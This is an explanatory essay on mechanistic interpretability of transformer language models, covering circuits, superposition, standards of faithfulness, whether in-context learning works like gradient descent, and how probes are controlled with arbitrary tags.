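# Checking whether descriptions of a trained neural network match its internal structure

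## What is inside a trained network, and what descriptions say about it

An architectural description of a neural network is a statement that the trained network contains certain parts with certain jobs. For example, people often say that a language model (a network that produces text) has a memory for facts, a planner, a model of the world, a workspace, or a persona. Some mean this literally and others metaphorically. In both cases the statement is about the inside of the network, so someone can, at least in principle, check it by inspecting the network.

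A trained network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the *weights*, also called parameters, which then stay the same from one prompt to the next. A large language model has billions or even trillions of them. The network computes its *activations* from the weights for one particular input, so they change with every prompt. Researchers can read all of these numbers and overwrite them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out that any neuroscientist would envy such data. Yet even with the complete list, a person can predict almost nothing about how the model will respond to a new prompt.

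### One prompt, followed through a transformer

Most large language models are *transformers*, which are easiest to understand by following one sentence through one of them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that is very small by current standards. They used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary".

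Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. At this stage the vector depends only on the token and its position, so the final "to" has the same vector as a "to" at the same position in any other sentence.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several *attention heads* (again twelve), and a *feed-forward* part, which many papers call an MLP. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update at layer *l* as

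h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l),

where h is the running vector for one token, a is what the attention heads add and f is what the feed-forward part adds. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed thinking of it as a communication channel. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it with some of its weights, and "writes" by adding its result back in. The stream does no processing itself, but everything that one layer passes to another goes through it.

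Attention heads are the only parts that move information between tokens. At the final "to", a head computes a vector called a query from that token's stream, and a key and a value from the stream of each token up to and including that one. It compares the query with each key and turns the results into shares that sum to one. The head then mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by its output weights, and adds the result to the stream at "to". When the share for "Mary" is large, researchers say that the head "attends to" Mary. Elhage and colleagues stress that the query and key weights determine which tokens a head takes information from, while the value and output weights separately determine what it copies.

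A feed-forward layer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of weights to produce a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, whose entries are called *neurons*. A nonlinear function then suppresses the low entries, and a second multiplication returns the list to the vector's original length. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the layer as combining information that the attention heads have brought together, such as "Golden Gate" and "Bridge", and adding associated facts from its weights, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco.

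After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final "to" into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns these scores into probabilities. On 100,000 sentences like the Mary-and-John one, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

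### What engineers designed and what training left behind

Engineers designed nearly everything in that walk-through. They chose the number of layers and heads and wrote the formulas, so they know them exactly. But nobody wrote down what a given head or neuron contributes to finishing a sentence about Mary and John. Training starts from random weights and nudges them, over trillions of predictions, towards values that make the right next word a little more likely. Davies and Khakzar (2024) make the same distinction in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, where they say that researchers know the network's computation graph and its weights but cannot simply read off the knowledge those weights encode or the functions they perform.

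So Wang and colleagues had to find the heads' jobs by experiment. They noticed that three steps would solve the task: collect the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Then they looked for heads that carry out these steps, mostly by replacing activations with those from sentences with other names (a method related to the interchange intervention). At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first "John" and write into the stream that this name has occurred before, and where. At the final "to", a second group reads this signal and changes the queries of a third group, the "Name Mover Heads", so that they attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and copy that name towards the output. Including some supporting heads, the account covers 26 heads. A *circuit* is a set of units and connections, like this one, that researchers hold responsible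 for one behaviour.

A basic tool in such work is *ablation*, which means removing or neutralising a part of the network to see what changes. One method is to set a head's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the head's usual average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, so they switched to mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. The choice of sentences matters. Averaging over Mary-and-John sentences would have kept the information that some name occurs twice, since that is true of all of them, so they used sentences with three unrelated names instead.

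Then they ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, and the logit gap fell by only 5%. Other heads that had previously contributed little, or in different ways, took over the copying. Someone who ran only this experiment might have concluded that the Name Movers hardly matter.

### Why units and jobs come apart

As the backup heads show, the units that engineers designed are easy to identify but often do not have one job each. Some heads in the Mary-and-John circuit were of a type already known for continuing repeated sequences (after "A B … A", they raise the score of "B"), but here their output served as a pointer to the earlier "John". Wang and colleagues also found that the model still performed well when they ablated any single feed-forward layer after the first, but lost the ability when they ablated all of those layers, so the layers matter jointly.

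Single neurons are no better. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews many findings of neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and of representations spread over several heads or even layers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into small pieces called subcomponents, which can be grouped into larger parameter components. They found that the subcomponents in the attention layers typically span several heads. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the basic units of computation are functional, not architectural. It adds that depth is partly an implementation choice, since a computation over many layers can be flattened into fewer.

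Part of the reason may be that a model that predicts text about everything can use far more concepts than it has neurons in a layer. The *superposition* hypothesis holds that networks fit the extra concepts in by letting them overlap. For example, two neurons can store three concepts if each concept is a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. If one direction lies along the first neuron's axis, that concept uses only the first neuron, and the other two concepts use both. When only one concept is present, at strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1 and reading along the other two gives −0.5. A threshold at zero removes those false readings. When two concepts are present at once, each reads only 0.5, and when all three are present, they cancel. The scheme therefore works best when concepts seldom occur together, which is true of most concepts in text. A space with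 thousands of dimensions has room for very many directions that are almost at right angles, so the interference can be much milder than in the plane.

This picture assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. Sharkey and colleagues break it into the claims that adding the vectors of two concepts represents their combination, and that the length along a direction represents how strongly the concept is present. There is decent evidence that many concepts work like this. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they held its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. But Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that the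 strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are directions, is false for some networks, so a search only for directions can miss whatever the network stores in another form.

### Four kinds of description

Two descriptions of the same network can be about different things. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for distinguishing such descriptions, which *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains using a cash register. The task level, which Marr called "computational", describes what the register does, which is add. The algorithmic level describes the procedure and notation it uses, such as adding decimal digits from right to left with carrying. The implementation level describes the hardware, such as gears or a chip. Descriptions of language models fall roughly into these levels as follows.

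| Kind of description | Level | For the Mary-and-John sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural summary | Task | The model supplies the name that occurred only once |
| Algorithmic account | Algorithm | Collect the names, strike out the repeated one, output the rest |
| Claim about modules | Algorithm, tied to a place | One part of the network detects repeated names and another part uses the result |
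| Circuit | Implementation, with labels from the algorithm | These 26 heads, at these tokens, connected in this way |

Most architectural descriptions are claims about modules, parts of the network said to do one job, and these claims are awkward to check. Someone who says "the model has a planner" is using a term from the algorithm to assert that some part of the network corresponds to it. Good behaviour cannot establish that such a part exists. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of sum one does on a clock face. A person would use ordinary carrying, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Anyone who had said the network contained a "carry unit" would have predicted every answer correctly but been wrong about its internal structure.

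Researchers disagree somewhat about what belongs at the implementation level, the lowest of Marr's levels. He et al. would include a claim like "these neurons encode the number of the subject". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve that level for the matrix multiplications and the hardware, about which they say essentially everything formal is already known. They place circuits one level higher. Davies and Khakzar add that Marr's levels are of little use until somebody has interpreted the network, because until then the "algorithm" is just the whole run from input to output, and the "representations" are just the vectors.

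*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to supply the missing interpretation. Sharkey and colleagues describe its aim as understanding a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to change it deliberately. Researchers take two approaches. In reverse engineering, they break the network into pieces, guess what each piece does and test the guess. In concept-based work, they start with a role and look for the piece that fills it. People who use terms like "planner" or "workspace" have usually started with the role, so they already know what they hope to find.

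### What "faithful" means

Researchers call a good description of a network *faithful*, but they use the word in several senses, and a description can be faithful in one sense but not another. All of these senses contrast with *plausible*. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that claims to highlight the words behind each prediction but actually highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though every explanation would be false. Asking people to rate explanations does not test faithfulness either, because people who could see that an explanation was true of the model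 would not have needed it. The same problem arises with systems that put a model's activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a readout that describes the model as deciding to soften bad news, which is highly plausible but may be unfaithful.

The most demanding sense requires the description's parts and connections to match what the network computes on the way to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this explanatory faithfulness. They define an explanation that gives an intermediate result for each layer as faithful, over some set of inputs, to the extent that these results closely match the network's activations on those inputs. The Fourier account of modular addition could meet this standard and still strike most people as bizarre. A description that only mentions a "planner" gives no intermediate results to compare,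 so it cannot be tested until someone specifies which activations would represent the plan.

Circuits are usually called "faithful" in a weaker sense, meaning that they reproduce the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their 26 heads except the feed-forward layers and some other parts, then measured the logit gap again. It came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit had 87% of the performance. That figure doesn't depend on the names they gave the heads, so evidence for the names has to come from elsewhere, such as their finding that the three Name Mover Heads copy a name successfully more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Matching the outputs also doesn't show that the list of parts is complete. A cruder circuit came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the detailed one, even though it lacked the backup heads that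 the model falls back on. When Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would make their own circuit and the full model differ, they found sets that produced a difference of up to 3.09.

In a third usage, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, call a decomposition faithful if its pieces add up to the weights of the original network. This is stricter than matching outputs in one respect, because networks with different weights can behave identically. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, and rotating every matrix that touches it to compensate, leaves the outputs unchanged. But the condition can be met without explaining anything. If you subtract random numbers from the weights, those numbers and the remainder still add up to the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore distinguish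 "parameter-faithful", which requires only that the pieces add up, from "mechanistically faithful", which requires that on any given input the important pieces are enough to produce the output, no matter which of the other pieces are removed.

Even within one narrow usage, the measures can conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations that pick out the input words behind a prediction. One common test is whether the prediction stays the same when only those words are kept, and another is whether it changes when they are deleted. Suppose a film review contains two damning words, either of which is enough for a negative verdict, and the explanation names only one. It does very well on the first test and very badly on the second. Shanklin and colleagues show that such measures can rank the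 same two explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that the choice of measure must be justified by the intended use.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness was useful. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a critic can always find an input where it doesn't match the model. They called instead for assessing how faithful a description is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

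## Turning a description into claims that can fail

Suppose someone says that a language model has a planner because it writes good rhyming couplets. If the second line rhymes, they can credit the planner, and if it doesn't, they can say that the planner slipped up. To make the claim testable, they have to spell out what "planner" commits them to. For example:

- Which parts exist: before the second line begins, some activations stand for the word that will end it.
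- What they receive, hold and send: they receive the sound of the first line's last word, hold a rhyme for it such as "night", and influence every word of the second line.
- Where they sit: at the line break, in the middle layers.
- What would break without them: the second line would still make sense but would rhyme only by luck.
- Over which inputs this holds: English couplets, and perhaps nothing else.

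People are often vague about what a part of the network holds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction in its activations, and for something in the input, such as a curve. Philosophers call the thing inside the network the *vehicle* and what it stands for the *content*. A testable claim names both, which here are certain activations and a certain rhyme word.

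The claim that a model plans its rhymes also needs to be tested against an alternative, such as that the model chooses one word at a time and looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. Both accounts predict rhymes, so rhyming couplets can't distinguish them. A researcher could test them by replacing the activations at the line break with ones from a poem whose next rhyme is "day". If the model plans ahead, the whole second line should change so that it leads up to "day". If it looks for a rhyme only at the end, the line should begin as it did before.

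### Four grades of claim

Two people can both call a network a "planner" and mean claims of very different strength. Most of these claims fall into four grades of strength, and each grade needs its own evidence and its own kind of competing explanation to test against.

1. The network behaves as if the part existed. The evidence is outputs, on inputs where a rival description predicts different ones.
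2. The network computes the same intermediate quantities as the description. Someone has to find these quantities in the activations and show that later layers use them. The rival is another procedure that gives the same answers.
3. The quantities sit in a separable place. Disturbing that place should disrupt the described job and little else. The rival is that the same quantities are spread over many parts that also do other jobs.
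4. Specific weights carry out the step. Researchers have to work out from the weights what they do, or build the step by hand and compare. The rival is a different set of weights that reaches the same quantities by another route.

For grade 2, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adopts three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if removing that information makes the model do worse at its task, and if someone can make the model misrepresent the property. To test the third condition, a researcher inserts activations from an input that has the property into a run on an input that lacks it. The model should then make the predicted mistake.

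A claim can reach one grade without first reaching the grade below it. If a step's weights span several attention heads, someone might work out exactly what those weights do (grade 4) without finding a single place in the network where the step happens (grade 3).

### A worked case: gradient descent in the prompt

If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word, a language model will usually translate it. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, because the model picks up the task from the prompt while its weights stay fixed. A popular explanation is that a transformer learns from the examples in its prompt by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks. But gradient descent needs an adjustable weight, a loss (a measure of error) and a step size. Since the model's own weights are fixed, anyone who proposes this explanation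 has to say what is adjusted instead.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a precise answer for one simple case. They imagined a small linear model, y = Wx, that exists only implicitly while the transformer processes the prompt. Its loss on N example pairs is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by

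ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

With a starting weight of 0, the errors Wx − y for the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) are −2 and −4. Multiplying each error by its x and adding gives −2 − 8 = −10. With a learning rate of 0.1, ΔW = −(0.1/2) × (−10) = 0.5, so the prediction for the query x = 3 is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

A single attention layer can produce the same number. Von Oswald and colleagues used linear attention, which omits the softmax, the step that turns match scores into shares. Each example token contains an x and its y side by side, and the query token contains 3 and a placeholder 0. The researchers chose key and query weights that pick out x and ignore y, value weights that compute the error Wx − y, and output weights that multiply the result by η/N, which is 0.05 here.

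| Example | Key × query | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 × 3 = 3 | −2 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 × 3 = 6 | −4 | −24 |

The products add up to −30, and multiplying by 0.05 gives −1.5. The layer adds this to the placeholder, and a final change of sign gives 1.5. The two methods agree because both compute the sum of error × example x × query x. Gradient descent multiplies by the query x after summing over the examples, whereas attention multiplies each example's term by it before summing.

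The pairs follow y = 2x, so the right answer is 6, and after one step the prediction is still well short of it. The first layer has also changed the example tokens, lowering their y values from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3, the amounts the small model has yet to explain. A second layer with the same weights brings the prediction to 2.625, exactly what a second step of gradient descent gives. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weight, but this network changes the data instead, so the learned weight of 0.5 need not appear anywhere in the activations. Someone testing the claim at grade 2 should look for 1.5 and 3.

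The same prompt distinguishes gradient descent from two alternatives. A network that solved the regression exactly would output 6 straight away. A network that applied softmax to the scores 3 and 6 would give the examples weights of about 5% and 95%, and if it then used those weights to average their y values, it would output 3.9. This method is a soft version of *nearest-neighbour* prediction, which relies on the examples most similar to the query, and its output here can never exceed 4.

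### How the claim fared in small networks

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never produce them. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples of ten numbers. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent at the best learning rate.

The two methods' predictions were almost identical, even on inputs larger than any in training, where both did badly. I think the shared failure is stronger evidence than the shared success, because an exact solver would have solved the larger inputs correctly too.

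A single layer has hardly any intermediate quantities to check, and the step has no other layer to occur in, so the interesting evidence is about the weights (grade 4). Once corrected for overall scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones. A layer with weights halfway between the two performed as well as either.

Plain gradient descent was the wrong description of networks with more layers, since trained networks of two and five layers outperformed the same number of gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the x values between steps, fitted almost perfectly. The two descriptions require different weights, because plain gradient descent changes only the y part of a token, while GD++ also changes the x part. In a network that applied one layer three times, the trained weights had the extra entries that GD++ requires.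 The evidence is weaker for five separate layers, where the fit required ten additional tuned numbers and mixing trained with constructed weights now made the loss worse.

Real language models differ from these networks in several ways. For example, text doesn't arrive with x and y in the same token. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step rather than two. Just before its performance jumped, its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests the layer was copying each y next to its x.

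Another difference is the softmax. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that, with suitable weights, the output of one softmax head approaches the direction of a gradient step as the prompt grows, though its length can differ. A third difference is that tokens in a language model cannot attend to later tokens. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes results showing that the construction then becomes a form of gradient descent that takes the examples one by one with a fixed step size and may never reach the best solution. In the example above, the token (1, 2) could no longer attend to (2, 4), so the first layer would lower its y to 1.9 instead of 1.5. Both results concern what weights could do, not what pretraining on text produces.

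### How it fared in pretrained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that people were applying a claim about small networks to language models. The small networks had trained only on regression problems in a fixed format, whereas language models train on ordinary text. Shen and colleagues therefore tested the claim on LLaMa-7B, a language model from Meta.

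Shen and colleagues' best evidence at grade 1, on behaviour, is about the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch does not depend on order, so swapping (1, 2) and (2, 4) in the calculation above does not change the result. LLaMa-7B's output probabilities changed considerably when Shen and colleagues put the same eight examples from a news-classification dataset in ten different orders. Versions of gradient descent that take examples one at a time do depend on order, but fine-tuning the model with two such versions still produced less variation than reordering the prompt did.

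Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same examples it would otherwise have seen in the prompt, and compared the ten most probable next tokens. The fine-tuned and prompted models shared fewer of these tokens than two prompted runs with the examples in different orders. This is weaker evidence against equivalence than it looks, because most pairs of fine-tuned models from different learning rates and stages of training also had little overlap. By that standard, two runs of gradient descent wouldn't count as equivalent either. They also had to guess which weights might contain the implicit small model, since trying every subset was infeasible.

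In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) tested whether language models use the examples in a prompt more like gradient descent or more like a nearest-neighbour classifier. They gave the same examples from six text-classification datasets to three language models, a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a logistic regression classifier that stood in for gradient descent. The language models' answers agreed slightly more with nearest-neighbour. However, the nearest-neighbour classifier had only the examples in the prompt to go on, so it returned their most common label, and a language model that did the same would have agreed with it perfectly.

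Their accuracy figures suggest another possible explanation, that the model mostly uses the examples to identify a task it already knows. On film reviews, GPT-4o-mini scored 92% with one example and 92% with thirty, while nearest-neighbour rose from 68% to 73%. The model apparently already knew how to tell good reviews from bad. But on a dataset of offensive language, its accuracy rose from 58% to 74%, so the examples did help there. Swapping the labels in the prompt, so that good reviews are labelled "negative", could separate the explanations. A gradient-descent learner should follow the new labels, while a model that only recognises the task should still label good reviews "positive".

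Some behavioural evidence favours gradient descent. Narnoli and Surdeanu describe a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues, who found that rare examples influence language models more than common ones, as one would expect if the models learn from their errors. Many error-driven procedures would have this effect, though, so the finding doesn't distinguish gradient descent from the others.

Neither Shen and colleagues nor Narnoli and Surdeanu looked for the intermediate quantities in activations, so their experiments leave grades 2 and 3 open. Narnoli and Surdeanu report that Deutch and colleagues compared the two processes internally in 2024 and found major differences in how information flows through the model. This counts against a close match, at least for the version of the claim that Deutch and colleagues examined.

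On the weights (grade 4), Shen and colleagues calculated that the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMa's key and query matrices to be zero, but far fewer entries in the real matrices are even close to zero. However, von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match. Rotating the residual stream would also fill in the zeros without changing any output. A proper check would therefore need to look for the construction in all its equivalent forms. Shen and colleagues' other objection is stronger. The construction divides by the number of examples, which changes with the prompt, so a model's fixed weights cannot contain it. Softmax might handle this division, since its shares always sum to one, but the claim would then be about a different construction.

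The claim that pretrained models learn any task from the prompt by gradient descent looks wrong, but a narrower claim about particular layers and kinds of task could still be right.

### A version that cannot fail

There is also a version of the claim that is true of every transformer. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that removing examples from the prompt and making a certain change to the feed-forward weights gives exactly the same output as leaving the examples in. For a simplified block, the change is

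ΔW = (W δA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²,

where A(x) is the attention output without the examples and δA is the difference the examples make to it. Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives W δA, which is just what was missing. As examples arrive one by one, the changes form a sequence that can be written as gradient descent.

The result is not strong support because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient-descent form follows from simple algebra. Suppose a weight goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 7, then to −2. For each move, we can choose a linear loss whose slope makes one gradient step land on the next number. Any sequence counts as gradient descent if we can choose the loss afterwards, so the claim can fail only if we fix the loss in advance, for instance as the squared error on the examples.

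Dherin and colleagues ran such a test on a transformer trained on linear regression. They compared the implied weight changes with those from actual fine-tuning on the same examples, and the two pointed in similar directions. The test could have failed, so the result is evidence, but only about small networks trained for regression.

### What philosophers ask of a mechanism

Williams and colleagues use a common definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. They warn against treating behaviour as a distraction from the inner workings, since a part has a role only in relation to what the whole system does. Unusual cases and patterns of failure can also point to a particular algorithm, as when gradient descent and the trained attention layer both failed on larger inputs.

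*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes how researchers can find mechanisms with strategies from the life sciences. They break a behaviour into sub-functions, assign each to a part of the system, and then try to reassemble the system. The paper's main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier in which some neurons seemed to detect curves. A rival explanation was that these neurons detected a few particular curved objects. Olah's team tested the neurons on artificial curves, and they responded regardless of the curves' colour or fill. One of the researchers then set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a *severe test*, meaning one that the hypothesis would very probably have failed if it were false.

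Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition with four requirements. An explanation in mechanistic interpretability must be:

- model-level, so it concerns the network itself and not a larger system with tools, prompts and a sampling method
- ontic, so the things it mentions really exist in the network and aren't just useful fictions
- causal-mechanistic, so it traces an unbroken chain from cause to effect, where a correlation or a statement of purpose would not be enough
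- falsifiable.

The weight change in Dherin and colleagues' theorem fails the ontic requirement, since, as they say themselves, the hardware never computes it.

These demands overlap a good deal, but they differ on whether a network has one correct description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains its own explanation, which researchers should try to match stage by stage. Williams and colleagues reject the search for a single true decomposition and would judge a description by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. In the two-example calculation, one can describe the first layer as changing an implicit weight from 0 to 0.5 or as changing the targets from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3. Williams and colleagues could accept either description, depending on the purpose. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, the second is better because its numbers are in the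 activations.

The disagreement is smaller in practice than it sounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what people want it for and which concepts they already have. A researcher can choose a level of description for practical reasons and still be wrong about what the network computes at that level.

Kästner and Crook's demand for severe tests is stricter than a demand for falsifiability, because a falsifiable claim may have passed only easy tests. They also want an account of how the whole system works, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness over a chosen set of inputs. By the severe-test standard, the match between trained and constructed weights in a one-layer network is strong evidence. Similar accuracy on news classification is much weaker evidence, because logistic regression, nearest-neighbour and all three language models scored within about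 a percentage point of each other when given ten examples.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

All of this assumes that people could understand the right description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, which is roughly the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise (do well on data they haven't seen). The strong version covers everything important for the network's behaviour, and the weak version covers most of it. Both allow people plenty of time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The principle would be false if a network relied on many "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms.

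Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments that the principle is true. They restrict it to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class" and leave defining that class to future work. Until someone defines it, it is hard to say what would refute the principle, since a failed attempt to understand a network may only mean that researchers need more time. Successes like GD++ are encouraging, but they come from small networks on problems whose mathematics people already knew well.

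They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without at least the weak version. The weak version also matters for testing individual descriptions. Ruling out rival descriptions identifies the right one only if somebody has thought of it, and nobody could think of the right description for a network full of concepts alien to humans.

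## Finding where a described part might be

After specifying what a planner or a memory should hold, a researcher still has to find activations or weights that could be that part. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two search orders, *where-then-what* and *what-then-where*. Reverse engineering uses the first, starting with a circuit that reproduces the behaviour. Concept-based work uses the second, starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for activations that behave like its variables.

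The two orders have different measures of success. A good circuit has a low *circuit error*, which is the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different output from the full model. A good algorithm has a high *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA). To measure this, researchers replace some of the network's activations with those from another input and count how often the network then gives the output the algorithm predicts.

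Starting from a circuit makes sense when people can specify a behaviour but don't know how the network produces it, as with modular addition. However, a circuit that matches the model's average performance on a task can still be a poor approximation on individual prompts, as Miller and colleagues found in work cited by Sharkey and colleagues.

Starting from an algorithm suits claims that are already precise, such as the gradient-descent account that predicts the values 1.5 and 3. It is also the usual order for architectural descriptions. But Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose algorithms to test. Many researchers mix the two orders, as Wang and colleagues did with the Mary-and-John task. Either order can produce several incompatible answers, so the result is only a candidate.

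### What counts as a place

Both searches need a unit to search over, and every choice of unit assumes something about how the network stores information.

| Unit | What the choice presupposes | Known trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A concept lies along one axis of the activations | Many neurons respond to unrelated things |
| Attention head | One head does the job, and does only that job | Heads share jobs and back each other up |
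| Layer | The step happens at one depth | A step can span layers, and each layer does much else |
| Direction | A concept is a line in activation space | Some concepts need more than one dimension |
| Learned feature | Concepts are directions, and only a few are present at once | The features depend on the text used to find them |

The learned features in the last row usually come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. The autoencoder learns these directions, so researchers may find concepts they weren't looking for. But the approximation loses information that the model evidently uses. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth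 of the computing power.

The text used to train an autoencoder also affects which features it finds. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one. So a failure to find a "refusal" feature may be due more to the autoencoder than to the model.

### What a probe can read

Probes are the simplest tool for starting with a described part and looking for where it might be in the network. Suppose someone claims that a network represents each word's part of speech. A researcher can run the network on sentences in which people have labelled every word with its part of speech, and save the activations for each word at one layer. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from these activations, without changing the network, and test it on new sentences. The simplest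 kind is a *linear* probe, which multiplies the activations by a matrix to get a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score.

A high score can come from the probe's own learning, though. If the word can be identified from the activations, a flexible probe can memorise that "horse" is a noun. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe on those tags. Grammar doesn't predict the arbitrary tags, so the probe can only succeed by recognising words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang define the probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the original task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary tags.

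They tested this on ELMo, a language network from before transformers took over, with 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have about the same accuracy, but the large one could have got nearly all of its score by memorising. The control can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may have scored higher only because it makes words easier to tell apart.

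A simpler case shows why 90% accuracy can mean very little. Suppose a probe classifies 1,000 words as nouns or non-nouns, half of them are nouns, and it gets 900 right. Someone then replaces the label of each word in the vocabulary with the result of a coin toss and retrains the probe, which gets 850 right. Guessing would get about 500. To reach 850, the probe could have memorised 700 words and guessed the other 300, getting half of those right. The same strategy would get about 850 right with the real labels, so only 50 of the 900 correct answers are evidence that the activations represent whether a word is a noun. A probe with 88% accuracy on the real labels and 55% on the coin tosses would be much better evidence, despite its lower accuracy on the real labels.

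Low selectivity means only that researchers cannot tell what the probe has used, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. It doesn't show that the network lacks the category. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether success on arbitrary tags comes entirely from the probe. Its probe scored 74% on them, yet looked the most selective by other tests. The tags depend on which word is present, and the network's activations may contain that information in a convenient form. So the control measures both how well the probe memorises and how easily it can recognise the words.

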